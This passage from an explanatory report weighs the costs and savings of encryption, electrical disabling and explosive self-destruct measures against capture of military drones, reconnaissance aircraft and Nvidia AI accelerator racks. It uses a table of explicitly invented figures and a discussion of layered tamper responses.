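The table applies the rule to three kinds of equipment. All the figures are invented except the price of the rack. The drone flies once, so its figures are per flight, and those for the other two are per year. The expected saving is the chance of capture multiplied by the loss avoided.

| Equipment | Mechanism | Expected saving | Fitting and weight | Upkeep | False firing | Harm to people | Total cost |
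|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Encryption and key erasure | $540 | $10 | $10 | $25 | $0 | $45 |
| Drone | Adding a burning charge | $108 | $100 | $20 | $25 | $50 | $195 |
| Aircraft | Erasing and disabling the electronics | $1,400,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $850,000 |
| Aircraft | Adding demolition charges | $300,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 | $1,070,000 |
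| Rack | Electrical disabling | $17,290 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $5,050 | $0 | $12,050 |
| Rack | Explosive charges instead | $17,290 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $9,100 | $10,000 | $54,100 |

The drone costs $5,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the enemy in readable condition. It carries $3,000 worth of information and a $300 computer. Encryption with key erasure protects 90 per cent of the information and is clearly worthwhile. A burning charge could then protect only the remaining $300 of information and the computer. With a 20 per cent chance of loss, that saves an average of $120 per drone, which is less than the charge costs. At the GAO's figure of $3,372 a unit, tamper protection would cost two-thirds as much as the drone.

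Destroying the computer would achieve especially little if it were a Jetson Orin. Nvidia describes the Orin as an inexpensive module for civilian robotics and machine vision, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026), and Russia can get them despite sanctions. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) describes one found in a Russian cruise missile. According to DroneXL, that module dates from spring 2025, so it was not stock from before the full-scale invasion.

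Under the Pentagon's rules, neither an unmodified commercial module nor the drone's waypoints would count as critical program information, the category that tamper protection covers. DAU lists both as exclusions. The target-recognition software might qualify. Ordinary security measures such as encryption could still protect the waypoints.

The reconnaissance aircraft costs $150 million, carries a crew of ten and has a 1-in-200 chance of capture each year. Its capture would do $400 million of damage. Erasing and disabling the electronics would prevent 70 per cent of that damage, which justifies the cost. Demolition charges throughout the airframe would prevent only another 15 per cent, and a false firing could kill the crew.

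An uncrewed stealth drone could give the opposite result. If demolition charges prevented $250 million of damage by hiding its design, they would save $1.25 million a year and, with no crew to endanger, cost $950,000. The owner might still prefer an air strike or a demolition team, since neither adds weight to the aircraft or can destroy it by accident on an ordinary flight.

The rack is a Vera Rubin NVL72, from the generation after Nvidia's Blackwell. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, cites a June 2026 estimate by the research firm Bernstein that one costs about $9.1 million. Its 72 accelerators and their attached memory make up about $5.05 million of that. In this example, we assume that the rack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of capture each year and that the captor's gain would harm the owner's country by twice the rack's price. Both mechanisms work 95 per cent of the time and misfire once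 in 1,000 years.

Electrical disabling is therefore worthwhile even for a rack at fairly low risk. Explosive charges would be worthwhile only if the annual chance of capture exceeded about 1 in 320. At an exposed site with a 1-in-50 chance, the charges would easily save more than they cost, but electrical disabling would deny the captor the same computing power for less than a quarter of the price.

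Protection is easier to justify for more expensive racks, because it need not cost more to install and maintain. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) cites analysts' estimates of about $4 million for a Blackwell Ultra rack and $21 million for a Rubin Ultra rack. On the same assumptions, explosive charges would break even at an annual chance of capture of 1 in 155 for the Blackwell Ultra rack and 1 in 605 for the Rubin Ultra rack.

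The chance of capture is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the crewed aircraft's chance of capture were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 200, protecting its electronics would save only $140,000 a year and would no longer be worthwhile. In a 2008 report, the GAO warned that inconsistent threat assessments could leave some technology exposed and give other technology more protection than it needed. The GAO also found that programme managers lacked models for estimating risks and costs.

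If all the aircraft in a fleet share one secret design, the owner should apply the rule to the fleet instead of to each aircraft, because the first capture does nearly all the damage. Protecting only half the aircraft may therefore achieve very little.

### Erase, disable, then demolish

An owner can combine methods, starting with the one that is easiest to undo. The machine might erase its keys if it misses an expected message and disable the chip if someone opens the casing, and a crew member might order the demolition of whatever remained. In 2025, a team followed a similar sequence by hand when it recovered the sensitive equipment from the damaged MQ-9 and then demolished the rest.

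Erasing the keys at the first alarm, and disabling the accelerators only if a second, independent sensor also raises one, can greatly reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose a sensor in the rack gives one false alarm every ten years. If that sensor alone set off explosive charges, false firings would cost an average of $910,000 a year. If it only erased the keys, and reloading them cost $2,000, the average would be $200 a year. If the second sensor also raised an alarm in 1 per cent of these cases, disabling the accelerators would add an average of $5,050 a year. The owner would still save about $905,000 a year, but a captor could use the hardware if the second sensor missed the intrusion.

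Combining methods also limits what a captor gains when one fails. Half the charges in the GPU trials presented at BSides Las Vegas did not destroy the die. If the encryption keys had already been erased, a captor could use a surviving accelerator but could not decrypt the model stored beside it. The keys should be erased before the charge fires, because the explosion might cut power to the erasing circuit and leave the memory chip intact.

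The benefit is smaller if all the layers depend on the same trigger, because one missed intrusion then defeats them all. O'Gara and colleagues describe a PUF casing that reduces this problem because it needs no trigger while the device is off. A circuit measures the casing to derive the key. Once the device is running, the same circuit monitors the casing and deletes the key if it detects tampering.

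A gradual response can be too slow when someone opens a running server. If a captor could bypass the disabling circuit during even a short delay, the owner has to permanently disable the chip as soon as the first sensor reacts and accept more false firings.

Layering also makes little sense for a cheap drone, because encryption provides most of the benefit and each extra mechanism adds weight and another way to fail.
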